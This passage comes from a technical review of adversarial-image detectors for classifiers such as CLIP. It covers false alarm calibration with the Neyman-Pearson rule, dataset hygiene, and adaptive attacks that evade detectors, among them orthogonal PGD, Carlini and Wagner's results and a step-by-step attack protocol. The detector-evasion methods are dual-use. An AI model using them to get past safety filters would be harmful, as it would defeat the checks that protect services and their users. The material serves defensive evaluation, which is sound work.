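| Slight stretching | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The noise, which the researchers chose to be invisible, had a standard deviation of about 5 steps out of 255 and reduced ESRM's accuracy to chance. A photograph taken in poor light could easily contain as much noise. HFD's accuracy was also steadier when the researchers changed the shrinking method, varying by at most 0.31 percentage points, compared with up to 3.57 for ESRM.

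Mu and colleagues report only accuracy, so ESRM's 50.3% could mean that it flagged nearly every noisy picture or hardly any, and HFD's false alarm rate could be as high as 4%. They also didn't test compression after the attack, as happens when an app recompresses an upload.

### Ordinary pictures with noise, blur or pixelation

A more direct test is to run the detector on pictures that have been altered but not attacked. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) recommends that researchers consider testing defences on natural changes, using collections such as ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths. The paper argues that errors on noisy and adversarial images are two forms of the same phenomenon, which would help explain why detectors confuse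 the two kinds of image.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, ran such a test on CIFAR-10. Their detector tries to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and also checks how the classifier's answer changes when the picture changes slightly. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on unaltered pictures, then applied it to altered ones:

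| Ordinary pictures with | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Changed contrast | 4.7% |
| Changed brightness | 5.2% |
| Blur | 6.5% |
| Random noise | 35.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% |

Resetting the threshold on pictures with the same alteration brought every false alarm rate back to about 5%, but a service receives a mix of all these kinds of picture. In a related analysis, Yun and colleagues set the threshold using only noisy pictures, and the false alarm rate rose to 66% on cropped pictures and 54% on mirrored ones. When they pooled cropped, mirrored and noisy pictures, all three rates were between 4% and 6%. A service could not run that analysis, because its measurement requires the unaltered original, but the result is a good reason to use varied calibration images.

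How a detector handles one kind of corruption is a poor guide to how it handles others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that natural corruptions don't set off their detector, citing an accuracy of 96.43% on CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise. Given the results on pixelation and JPEG compression, it would be unwise to assume that the detector also tolerates those.

Ordinary images can raise false alarms even when they were collected to match a benchmark. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a method that tests whether batches of images differ statistically from a reference set. They ran its two component tests on batches of 50 ordinary images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. One test flagged 7.77% of the batches and the other 9.75%, although the usual target in their experiments was 5%. With stricter thresholds that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1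 batches, both tests still caught more than 99% of batches made up of PGD attacks at 4/255. The tests could therefore distinguish attacks from new ordinary images, but the original thresholds were set to detect any difference from the reference set, whether or not an attack caused it.

### Unusual images and attacked images

Some detectors test for any unusual input, not just adversarial ones. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains the classifier to put every input from outside the expected distribution into an added "outlier class". In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) present it as an advantage that their detector can also flag ordinary corruptions that harm the classifier. Such broad detection is useful if the aim is to find any image the classifier might get wrong.

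Flagging unusual pictures is much less useful for finding attacks. Suppose the photo service receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 2% are unusual in some harmless way and one in 100,000 is an attack. A detector that flags every unusual picture and every attack raises about 200,000 false alarms a day to find 100 attacks. Better training in recognising unusual pictures wouldn't help, because the detector already does that perfectly.

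Attacks can also look fairly normal, because they start from ordinary photographs and change them very little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) says it is unclear whether attacks count as out-of-distribution. Its method for finding unusual inputs caught 62.04% of attacks while rejecting 15.16% of legitimate inputs.

*Discerning the Chaos* (2024) aims to distinguish intentional perturbations from unintentional noise, but points out that people also alter pictures on purpose for harmless reasons, such as brightening them. Intent isn't visible in the pixels, so a workable rule is to train the detector with noisy, compressed and filtered pictures labelled as ordinary, and to send pictures that are merely unusual to a separate queue with its own budget.

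### Drawing the sample

The best source of ordinary images is the service's own traffic. The team should sample uploads at random over several weeks, covering nights, weekends and holidays, and save each file before the service resizes or recompresses it. A random sample may contain too few screenshots or night scenes to measure, so the team can collect more of them and then weight each group by its true share of uploads. Uploads are personal, so the team needs permission to keep them and a date for deleting them.

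A service that hasn't launched can start with public collections of full-size photographs. RAISE, made for research on image forgery, has about 8,000 raw camera files, and MIT-Adobe FiveK, made for research on photo editing, has 5,000. Both contain good photographs from dedicated cameras, so the team should run them through the service's app, with typical filters and compression, and add phone pictures and screenshots. Tests on these collections can reveal gross problems, but measuring the false alarm rate requires real uploads.

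For each image, the team should record the dimensions, camera model, app version, JPEG settings, and whether it is a screenshot or has a filter. Unlike the deepfake team, a service with the original file can read the compression settings from it. These settings describe only the latest compression, so a badly compressed picture resaved at quality 95 would be recorded as high-quality. Estimating block marks as well would help find such pictures.

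The range of compression also matters for training. In *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the JPEG compression factor while training their detector. A team can do the same with the range of compression settings in its uploads.

### Keeping near-duplicates together

Uploads contain many copies of the same picture, like the pornographic advert that spammers posted thousands of times. If copies end up in both the training and test sets, the detector may recognise pictures it was trained on, and its test accuracy will be higher than its accuracy on new pictures.

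Wan and Yang checked picture identities and file hashes to keep their training, calibration and test images separate, and kept every attacked picture in the same set as its original. A file hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone saves the picture again. A service should therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change little after resizing or compression. It should group each picture with its resized copies, its attacked versions and other shots from the same burst or video, then assign the whole group to one set. Keeping all of one user's uploads together is even safer, because they often come from the same camera and use the same filter.

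The team still needs to record how often each picture appears. A popular meme that sets off the detector causes a false alarm every time someone posts it, even though it counts as only one picture for training.

Repeated testing on the same images causes a similar problem, because designers gradually adapt the detector to them. Wan and Yang acknowledge that earlier reports had already used their evaluation images. Keeping one set of uploads untouched until the design is final helps prevent this.

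### False alarms by subgroup

A low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users' pictures. Suppose the photo service's overall rate is right at its limit of 0.024%, but every false alarm comes from screenshots, which make up 1% of uploads. The false alarm rate on screenshots is then 2.4%, a hundred times the overall rate.

The overall false alarm rate also depends on the mix of images. With the deepfake detector's rates, a service where 90% of pictures had a quality of 90 or above and 10% were below 50 would have a false alarm rate of about 15%. Reversing those shares would raise it to 79%, with no change to the detector. The team should therefore report rates by compression, camera, size, lighting and type of picture, along with the number of images in each group. Combinations of these factors matter too, since a cheap phone may produce noisy pictures that its owner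 then sends through an app that compresses them heavily.

### Attacks hidden among the ordinary images

Live traffic may already contain attacks, and counting them as ordinary images distorts the measurements. A sample of 100,000 uploads would contain about 108 attacks at the rate of one in 930 from the study of pornographic adverts. The photo service's limit of 0.024% allows 24 alarms in a sample that size. If the team set the threshold so that only 24 images exceeded it, the detector would flag at most 24 of the 108 attacks, and the team would count even those as false alarms.

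A statistical test on batches of images is unlikely to reveal a small share of attacks. When 1% of the images in each batch of 1,000 were attacks, Zhou and colleagues detected a difference in only 6.7% of batches, little more than the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

People have to check individual images instead. They can notice a wrong label even when the perturbation is too faint to see. Reviewers should label the highest-scoring images and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the classifier's answers. The random sample is needed because attacks that the detector misses will have low scores. Reviewers should examine each image at full size and as the classifier receives it, to catch image-scaling attacks.

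A wrong label isn't proof of an attack, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. The team can look for an earlier copy of the picture and compare the two, check whether the same account has posted similar cases, and run a detector that uses a different signal. If the evidence remains unclear, the picture should stay in the ordinary set. Removing every suspicious picture would also remove the most difficult ordinary ones, making the measured false alarm rate too low. The team can bound this effect by calculating the rate with and without the unresolved pictures.

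## Setting the threshold and proving the false alarm rate

A team can set the detector's threshold with ordinary images from its own service and no examples of attacks, because the false alarm rate depends only on how ordinary images score. The detection rate is then whatever the detector achieves at that threshold. But a sample gives only an estimate of the true false alarm rate, and at very low targets the estimate depends on a handful of images.

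### Taking a quantile of the scores

Some detectors use a fixed threshold. *TTP* (2025), which detects attacks on CLIP by putting a border around the image, sets its threshold at 0.8. A fixed threshold doesn't correspond to any particular false alarm rate, because the rate varies with the images.

Most teams would instead use a plain quantile. For a 1% target, they score 1,000 calibration images and set the threshold so that ten score above it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets the threshold for its detector, SAEgis, this way, with a 2% target and 100 images. This limits false alarms to 2% only on those 100 images, though the paper presents it as a guarantee for ordinary images in general. If the threshold is the second-highest of 100 scores, the true false alarm rate has a 40% chance of being above 2% and a 9% chance of being above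 4%.

These figures follow from an exact law, which *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) uses as its reference point. Suppose the n calibration scores and all future scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score. The true share of ordinary images that score below the threshold then follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The average share is k/(n + 1), but the share for any single calibration sample can be well above or below that.

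Yun and colleagues measured this spread on CIFAR-10 with a 5% target. They drew 100 calibration samples of each size and tested every resulting threshold on the same 5,000 other pictures:

| Calibration images | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation | Exceeded by 5% of thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 points | 7.04% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
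| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

The last row slightly understates the variation between large samples. All the samples came from one pool of 5,000 pictures, so any two samples of 2,500 had many pictures in common. Independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points.

Yun and colleagues use a slightly corrected quantile, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ for a target α, where the brackets mean rounding up. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below α on average over all possible calibration samples. But a service draws only one sample and then keeps its threshold for months, and that threshold's false alarm rate can still exceed α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that at most 5% of its ordinary cases were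 above the threshold. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to move the threshold up far enough to allow for an unlucky sample. The name comes from Neyman and Pearson's approach to statistical tests, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The rule sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank that satisfies

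Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

The symbols are:

- n, the number of calibration images
- α, the highest false alarm rate the team will accept
- δ, the accepted chance that the true false alarm rate is above α
- j, a possible number of calibration images scoring below the level that exactly a share α of all ordinary images exceed
- C(n, j), the number of ways to choose j images out of n

The sum is the probability that at least k of the n calibration scores lie below that level. When this happens, the k-th lowest score is below it, so the threshold is too low. The rule picks the lowest threshold for which this is unlikely enough.

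With 100 images and both α and δ at 5%, the plain quantile would leave five images above the threshold, but the rule can leave only one, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the true false alarm rate were exactly 5%, the chance of at most one image in 100 scoring above the threshold would be 3.7%, and the chance of at most two would be 11.8%. Only the first is below δ. SAEgis also uses the second-highest of 100 scores, for a nominal rate of 2%, but with the same confidence this supports a limit of only about 4.7%.

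The team has to finish the detector and fix α before it scores the calibration images. Trying several targets and keeping the most attractive result would raise the chance that the detector's false alarm rate exceeds the chosen target. For teams that want to compare thresholds first, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides an upper limit on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once.

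### How many images a target needs

The strictest threshold the rule can choose is the highest calibration score, where k = n. Only one term of the sum is then left, (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that no calibration image reaches the top share α. The smallest usable sample follows from requiring this to be at most δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this gives:

| Target false alarm rate | Smallest number of calibration images |
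| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.024% (three reviewers on the photo service) | 12,481 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

A service with ten million uploads a day can easily score 300,000 images. But if the calibration set is the minimum size, the threshold is the highest score in it, so a single overlooked attack could determine the threshold.

A larger sample also allows a less extreme threshold, which usually means catching more attacks. For a 0.1% target:

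| Calibration images | Images the rule leaves above the threshold | Share of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | 38 | 0.076% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

At 50,000 images, the plain quantile would leave 50 above the threshold instead of 38. Raising the threshold past those 12 extra images reduces the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds the target from about 50% to 5%.

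The same arithmetic limits how low a false alarm rate a test can prove afterwards. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three: if none of n patients has a side effect, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is 3/n. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would have an upper limit of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, which is still six times a target of 0.001%.

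### How VoteAlign sets its threshold

VoteAlign, which Wan and Yang published in November 2026, is the most thorough use of the rule on adversarial images so far. It protects a CLIP model whose weights stay unchanged, and works as follows:

1. Run CLIP once on the 224×224 picture. Keep the 768 numbers that summarise the picture after the 4th, the 8th and the 12th of its processing blocks.
2. Score these features with three small trained heads. The first two use all three blocks, and the third uses only the last.
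3. Put the three scores on a common scale by dividing each by its typical spread among ordinary pictures, then average them.
4. Raise an alarm if the average passes the threshold and a support vector machine, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, also labels the features as an attack.

The heads trained on 8,000 pairs of ordinary and PGD-attacked pictures. Two of them also had to minimise a ranking loss that concentrates on the ordinary pictures most likely to cause false alarms. Before each pass through the training data, Wan and Yang pick out the 1% of ordinary pictures with the highest scores. For each such picture z and attacked picture x, the loss is

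ln(1 + e^(1 + s(z) − s(x)))

where s is the head's score. If the attack scores 5 points higher than the ordinary picture, the loss is 0.02. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 2.1.

Wan and Yang then applied the Neyman-Pearson rule to the averaged score, using 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, a target false alarm rate of 0.1% and δ at 5%. The support vector machine can only cancel alarms, so the guarantee for the averaged score also holds for the complete detector, however much the errors of the two steps overlap.

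The complete detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 other ordinary pictures, a rate of 0.027%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.0372%, well below the target. The measured rate is lower than the 0.076% expected from the threshold alone because the support vector machine removes most of the alarms.

The researchers also varied the number of calibration images. With 3,000, the measured false alarm rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%, depending on which images they drew. With 20,000, it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%. The average false alarm rate rose slightly, from 0.021% to 0.026%, as the rule predicts, because with only 3,000 images the threshold has to be set at the highest score. Increasing the number of images from 3,000 to 10,000 also narrowed the range of detection rates by 92%.

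### Eight detectors at a 0.1% target

The attacks started from 5,000 ImageNet pictures, could change each colour value by at most 3/255, and counted only if CLIP's answer went from right to wrong. Wan and Yang set every detector's threshold with the same rule and the same 50,000 pictures. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are the two self-adjusting versions of PGD inside AutoAttack, which differ in the loss they raise. The attack columns give detection rates:

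| Detector | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 0.027% |
| TTP | 95.56% | 98.76% | 99.64% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 0.089% |
| CSR | 76.55% | 93.64% | 98.99% | 98.79% | 18.55% | 0.099% |
| GeoLID | 22.31% | 26.94% | 26.65% | 27.07% | 12.59% | 0.096% |
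| Feature squeezing | 21.46% | 29.26% | 36.56% | 35.75% | 34.77% | 0.079% |
| ResidualDiag | 19.37% | 27.14% | 40.90% | 40.44% | 4.78% | 0.080% |
| ResidualMSE | 18.30% | 25.44% | 39.27% | 38.52% | 4.68% | 0.084% |
| Defend-CLIP | 13.80% | 10.80% | 0.26% | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.053% |

Defend-CLIP compares how the features drift as noise increases, and CSR compares how they change after it filters out some frequencies. GeoLID combines LID values from several layers. The two Residual detectors are Wan and Yang's own controls.

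All eight detectors kept their false alarm rates within the 0.1% target on the test pictures, so the threshold rule worked for each of them. But the rule can't make a weak detector strong, as the last five rows show. The order of difficulty also varies by detector. APGD-DLR is the hardest attack for TTP and CSR but the easiest for Defend-CLIP.

VoteAlign missed one of the 3,066 successful 40-step PGD attacks. It missed 16 of the APGD-DLR attacks, while TTP missed 1,251. These results are limited because all the attacks targeted only the classifier, and none were designed to lower the detector's score. The attacks are also closely related, since four are versions of PGD and AutoAttack starts with PGD. The comparison leaves out DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which are the hardest attacks for many other detectors to catch.

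A busy service might prefer a simpler detector with only one head. Wan and Yang tested each head alone with the support vector machine, over five training runs. The third head caught 98.71% of the 40-step PGD attacks with 8 false alarms per 100,000 pictures, while the full detector caught 99.96% with about 27. On the photo service, with ten million uploads and 100 attacks a day, the single head would miss about one more attack a day and raise about 1,900 fewer false alarms. The 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate would be about 0.014%, below the three reviewers' limit of 0.024%. A team that chose this head because of these results would need new test pictures to confirm its false alarm rate.

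VoteAlign adds 2.62 milliseconds per picture to the time CLIP already takes. At that speed, one graphics card could check the photo service's daily uploads in a little over seven hours.

### Thresholds on new kinds of picture

Wan and Yang next moved the detectors, without retraining, to photographs of food, close-ups of textures and satellite images. They set a 0.5% target in two ways, first with the 50,000 ImageNet pictures and then with 3,000 pictures of the new kind. The results for satellite images were:

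| Detector | ImageNet threshold: detection | ImageNet threshold: false alarms | Satellite threshold: detection | Satellite threshold: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend-CLIP | 8.91% | 0% | 52.48% | 0.45% |
| GeoLID | 84.16% | 56.95% | 28.71% | 0.20% |
| ResidualDiag | 93.07% | 34.90% | 31.68% | 0.30% |
| ResidualMSE | 91.09% | 33.00% | 26.73% | 0.25% |
| Feature squeezing | 38.61% | 0.45% | 34.65% | 0.15% |
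| CSR | 89.11% | 0.05% | 97.03% | 0.20% |
| TTP | 99.01% | 0.05% | 99.01% | 0.05% |
| VoteAlign | 100.00% | 0% | 100.00% | 0% |

GeoLID's false alarm rate was more than a hundred times its target. The threshold was computed correctly, but the rule for setting it assumes that calibration images and future ordinary images come from the same distribution. A guarantee for ImageNet pictures doesn't extend to satellite images, which GeoLID scores as unusual even when nobody has altered them.

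Recalibration restored GeoLID's false alarm rate, but detection fell from 84% to 29%. Ordinary satellite images had scored about as high as many of the attacks, so a threshold high enough to pass those images also passed many of the attacks. GeoLID had reached 84% only by flagging more than half of all images. Recalibration improved detection for Defend-CLIP and CSR, whose ImageNet thresholds had been needlessly strict for satellite images.

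VoteAlign handled the change far better, but the test was small. Each collection had only 2,000 ordinary test pictures, so even with zero false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%. The percentages for satellite images imply only 101 successful attacks. On textures, VoteAlign raised five false alarms, a rate of 0.25%. The 95% upper bound is about 0.52%, just above the 0.5% target, so the test can't confirm that VoteAlign meets even that target.

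Much smaller changes also matter at low targets. Ramos and colleagues study scores that follow one half of a bell curve and become slightly more spread out after calibration. In that model, a 10% increase in spread has these effects:

| Target false alarm rate | True rate after the change | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13.5% | 1.3 times |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 2.8 times |
| 0.001% | 0.006% | 6 times |

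A service with a very strict target therefore has to recalibrate after changes that a more tolerant one could ignore.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) notes that its guarantee, which is of the same type, still holds if the proportions of the two classes change, as long as the images within each class stay the same. A sudden increase in attacks therefore doesn't invalidate the false alarm rate. The method also limits missed attacks by letting the detector leave some images undecided, which would suit a service with human reviewers. But it needs calibration attacks that resemble future ones, and attackers have good reason to use different ones.

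### Calibration images that resemble each other

The rule also assumes that calibration images are independent, which uploads often aren't. Suppose a sample of 50,000 images consists of 5,000 pictures that each appear ten times. For 50,000 images, the rule leaves at most 38 above the threshold. Copies have the same score, so at most three different pictures can be above it. Among 5,000 independent pictures, the chance that three or fewer lie above the true 0.1% level is about 26%. That is the team's actual risk of exceeding its target, which it would believe to be 5%.

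Most related images are similar rather than identical. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, derives how much information they contain. If images come in groups of m, the variance of the share below the threshold grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how strongly images in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. For bursts of ten photographs with ρ at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 50,000 images are worth about 26,000 independent ones.

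The correlation between scores is a poor substitute for ρ. Noonan scored 11,873 questions about paragraphs of text. Scores from the same paragraph had almost no correlation (−0.003), but whether they passed the 90th percentile was correlated at 0.064. The loss of information also depends on the threshold. In a collection of news documents, about 1,000 sentences carried as much information as 217 independent ones with the threshold at the median, and 621 with it at the 95th percentile. Extrapolating this improvement to a 0.1% target would be risky, because the formula is an approximation for many groups and a fixed, moderate target.

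Noonan also gives a strict guarantee that allows any dependence within groups, but it is impractical at such low rates. With groups of ten and a 0.1% target, it needs about 15 million calibration images to yield a finite threshold. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes another method for grouped data, but it restores only the average guarantee.

A simpler solution is to draw one image at random from each group and apply the Neyman-Pearson rule to those. In the example, that leaves 5,000 images, which is enough for a 0.1% target but allows only one image above the threshold. The guarantee then covers a different population, in which a meme posted 4,000 times counts as much as a photograph posted once. In one of Noonan's data sets, weighting groups equally instead of individual items raised the share above the same threshold from 10.9% to 15.9%. The team should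 therefore also count alarms over all uploads, including copies.

Shuffling calibration and test images together can hide these problems. Noonan describes a system for finding names in text. Its developers pooled 1,000 calibration scores with 500 test scores and split them at random 200 times. On average, 5.0% of the test scores were above the threshold, as intended, but with the original split, 9.4% were. Random splitting makes the two sets alike, so it can't reveal a difference between the images a team calibrated on and those that arrive later. A more realistic check is to calibrate on one period's uploads, keep the threshold fixed, and count the false alarms on uploads from a later period.

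## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates come from tests with standard attacks, which aim only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector has to make the classifier give a wrong label without setting off the detector. Tests with standard attacks measure only how often an attack gets past the detector by accident.

Even a tiny budget allows a vast number of altered images. If an attacker may change each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224×224 picture by at most one step, each value can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives up to 3^150,528 different images. Many of them may fool the classifier. PGD ends at one of these without using the detector's score, and a detector that flags that image may still pass another one close to it.

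Wan and Yang report a 99.97% detection rate for VoteAlign, but the rate could well be much lower against attackers who know the detector. An attacker with VoteAlign's weights could compute gradients through its three small networks and its support vector machine as easily as through CLIP.

The recent paper *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* tested its detector against standard attacks and against attacks that also targeted the detector. The detector measures how strongly CLIP matches an image to 70 general text prompts and passes 43 summary figures to a small network. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for PGD was 98.9% with standard attacks and 82.4% with detector-aware attacks. Across two datasets and three attacks, the detector-aware AUCs ranged from 76.9% to 86.0%. The paper gives no detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate for these attacks. If the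 scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 82.4% would catch about 16% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and about 4% at 0.1%.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the detector network of Metzen and colleagues. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

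- Zero knowledge: the attacker is unaware of the detector.
- Limited knowledge: the attacker knows the type of detector and how its builders trained it, but doesn't have its weights or the exact training data.
- Perfect knowledge: the attacker has everything, including the weights.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than expected against an attacker with zero knowledge of the detector, because this attacker used the Carlini-Wagner attack and many of the original tests had used weaker ones. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One detector, a separate neural network, caught 98% of standard Carlini-Wagner attacks on digits, but an attacker with perfect knowledge evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05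 to 2.31.

The most instructive case was a detector that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary. It caught 95% of standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. The detector would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there, but they found that their attack used an objective poorly suited to gradient-based search. With a new objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

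The successful attack needed a perturbation about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. But testing with only the first attack would have given a detection rate of 60%, when the true rate against a competent attacker was close to zero.

### Attack success at a fixed false alarm rate

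In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski and colleagues (2021) identified a common reason for such failures. Attackers usually combine their two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in a weighted sum. The search can then push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, or make the classifier very confident in a wrong label while the detector still flags the image. The researchers call this perturbation waste, because part of the allowed perturbation goes towards a condition that the image already meets. Their attack avoids it by working at each step on a condition that the image doesn't yet meet.

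They also defined a measure that covers both conditions, the attack success rate at N (SR@N). It is the share of attempted attacks that get the attacker's chosen label and raise no alarm when the detector's threshold is set for a false alarm rate of N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images got the chosen label and the detector flagged none of them, or that all the images got the label and the detector flagged 6%.

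SR@N differs from one minus the detection rate because it counts an attack that fails to change the label as a failure. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 images, 800 get the wrong label, and the detector flags 200 of those 800. The detection rate is 25%, but SR@5 is 60%, since 600 of the 1,000 attempts changed the label and escaped detection. A tester should report both figures, because a low SR@5 might be due to a good detector, a robust classifier or a poor attack, and the detection rate alone doesn't show how many attacks failed to change the label.

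Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the better result of their two attack versions:

| Detector | Success in the original paper | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 0.031 | SR@50, budget 0.031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (CIFAR-10) | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
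| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (CIFAR-10) | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The first budget is about 2.5 steps out of 255, and the second is about 8. Honeypot plants weaknesses in the classifier to lure attackers into using perturbations that the defence can detect. Dense Layer Analysis examines the classifier's internal features, and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that works on a transformed version of the image. The last column uses a threshold that would flag half of all ordinary images, which no service could accept. Even at that threshold, most attacks went undetected.

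The paper reports AUCs below 0.5 for all four detectors, so they did worse than guessing and usually scored attacked images lower than ordinary ones. However, a caption gives the ImageNet detector's AUC as almost exactly 0.5. That test also used a rebuilt version of Liu and colleagues' detector, which replaced the original set of simple classifiers with a small neural network and left out SRM, the larger set of measurements. The result is therefore strong evidence against SPAM measurements as a defence, but weaker evidence about the exact system that Liu and colleagues built.

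### A protocol for adaptive tests

These failures suggest a sequence of checks:

1. State what the attacker has: the classifier's weights, the detector's weights, its threshold, a number of queries, and a budget.
2. Run the attack on the classifier with the detector switched off. It should succeed almost every time, and every image should stay within the budget.
3. Attack the classifier and detector together, including any resizing and rounding that comes before them. In a comparison, attack each detector through its own score.
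4. Try several objectives. If the detector rounds, counts or makes random choices, replace that step with a smooth approximation for the search, then test the resulting images on the real detector.
5. Raise the budget well beyond the one in the threat model.
6. Try attacks made on a substitute model, and attacks that use only the system's answers.
7. Report SR@N and the detection rate at the threshold that the service will use.

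Testing with larger perturbation budgets helps check the attack, because the correct detection rate is known when the budget is unlimited. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with an ordinary photograph of something else, which the detector should flag no more often than any other ordinary photograph. The detection rate must therefore fall towards the false alarm rate as the budget grows. If it stays high, the attack's search for an image that evades the detector is probably failing.

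Attacks that use less information can check whether a fully informed attack is strong enough. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed one can, so the best fully informed attack should succeed at least as often. If trial and error with queries succeeds more often than the gradient attack, the gradients were misleading and the gradient attack needs repair.

In recent work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues give their attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attack's objective is the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, with fixed and equal weights. Such a sum can cause perturbation waste, so trying a second objective would make their test more convincing.

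For the last step, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. SR@5 also gives a minimum success rate for the attack on a service with a stricter false alarm limit, because raising the threshold can only let more of the same images through. For example, an attack with an SR@5 of 60% would succeed at least 60% of the time on a photo service that tolerates only 0.024% false alarms.

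### Falcon's adaptive tests

Falcon, which adds image-specific noise and checks whether the classifier's answer changes, has some of the best published results against informed attackers. Shen and colleagues tried three strategies. One confines the perturbation to the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier, where Falcon adds little noise. Another adds terms to the attack that make Falcon's noise weaker, or make it miss the perturbation or change the answer less. The last uses the attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. The detection rates on ImageNet, at a 5% false alarm rate, were:

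| Attack | Falcon trained on all 1,000 classes | Falcon trained on ten classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PGD | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| PGD, important regions only | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| PGD, added terms | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| PGD, method of Bryniarski and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, added terms | 63.8% | 51.7% |
| DSA, added terms, 200 queries | 82.4% | 75.5% |

The paper's summary states that Falcon maintains its accuracy against an adversary with complete knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 93% to 60%. The figures do support the more modest claim that its detection rate stays above 50%. In the same paper, feature squeezing caught about 0.1% of attacks made with the method of Bryniarski and colleagues, and MagNet about 1%. False alarm rates matter when comparing these figures. One table gives Falcon 68% where another gives 52% for the same kind of test, and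 the higher figure allows 10% false alarms.

Falcon passes one of the checks above, because the DSA attack did worse than the attacks with gradients, as it should. However, DSA was limited to 200 queries, which is not many.

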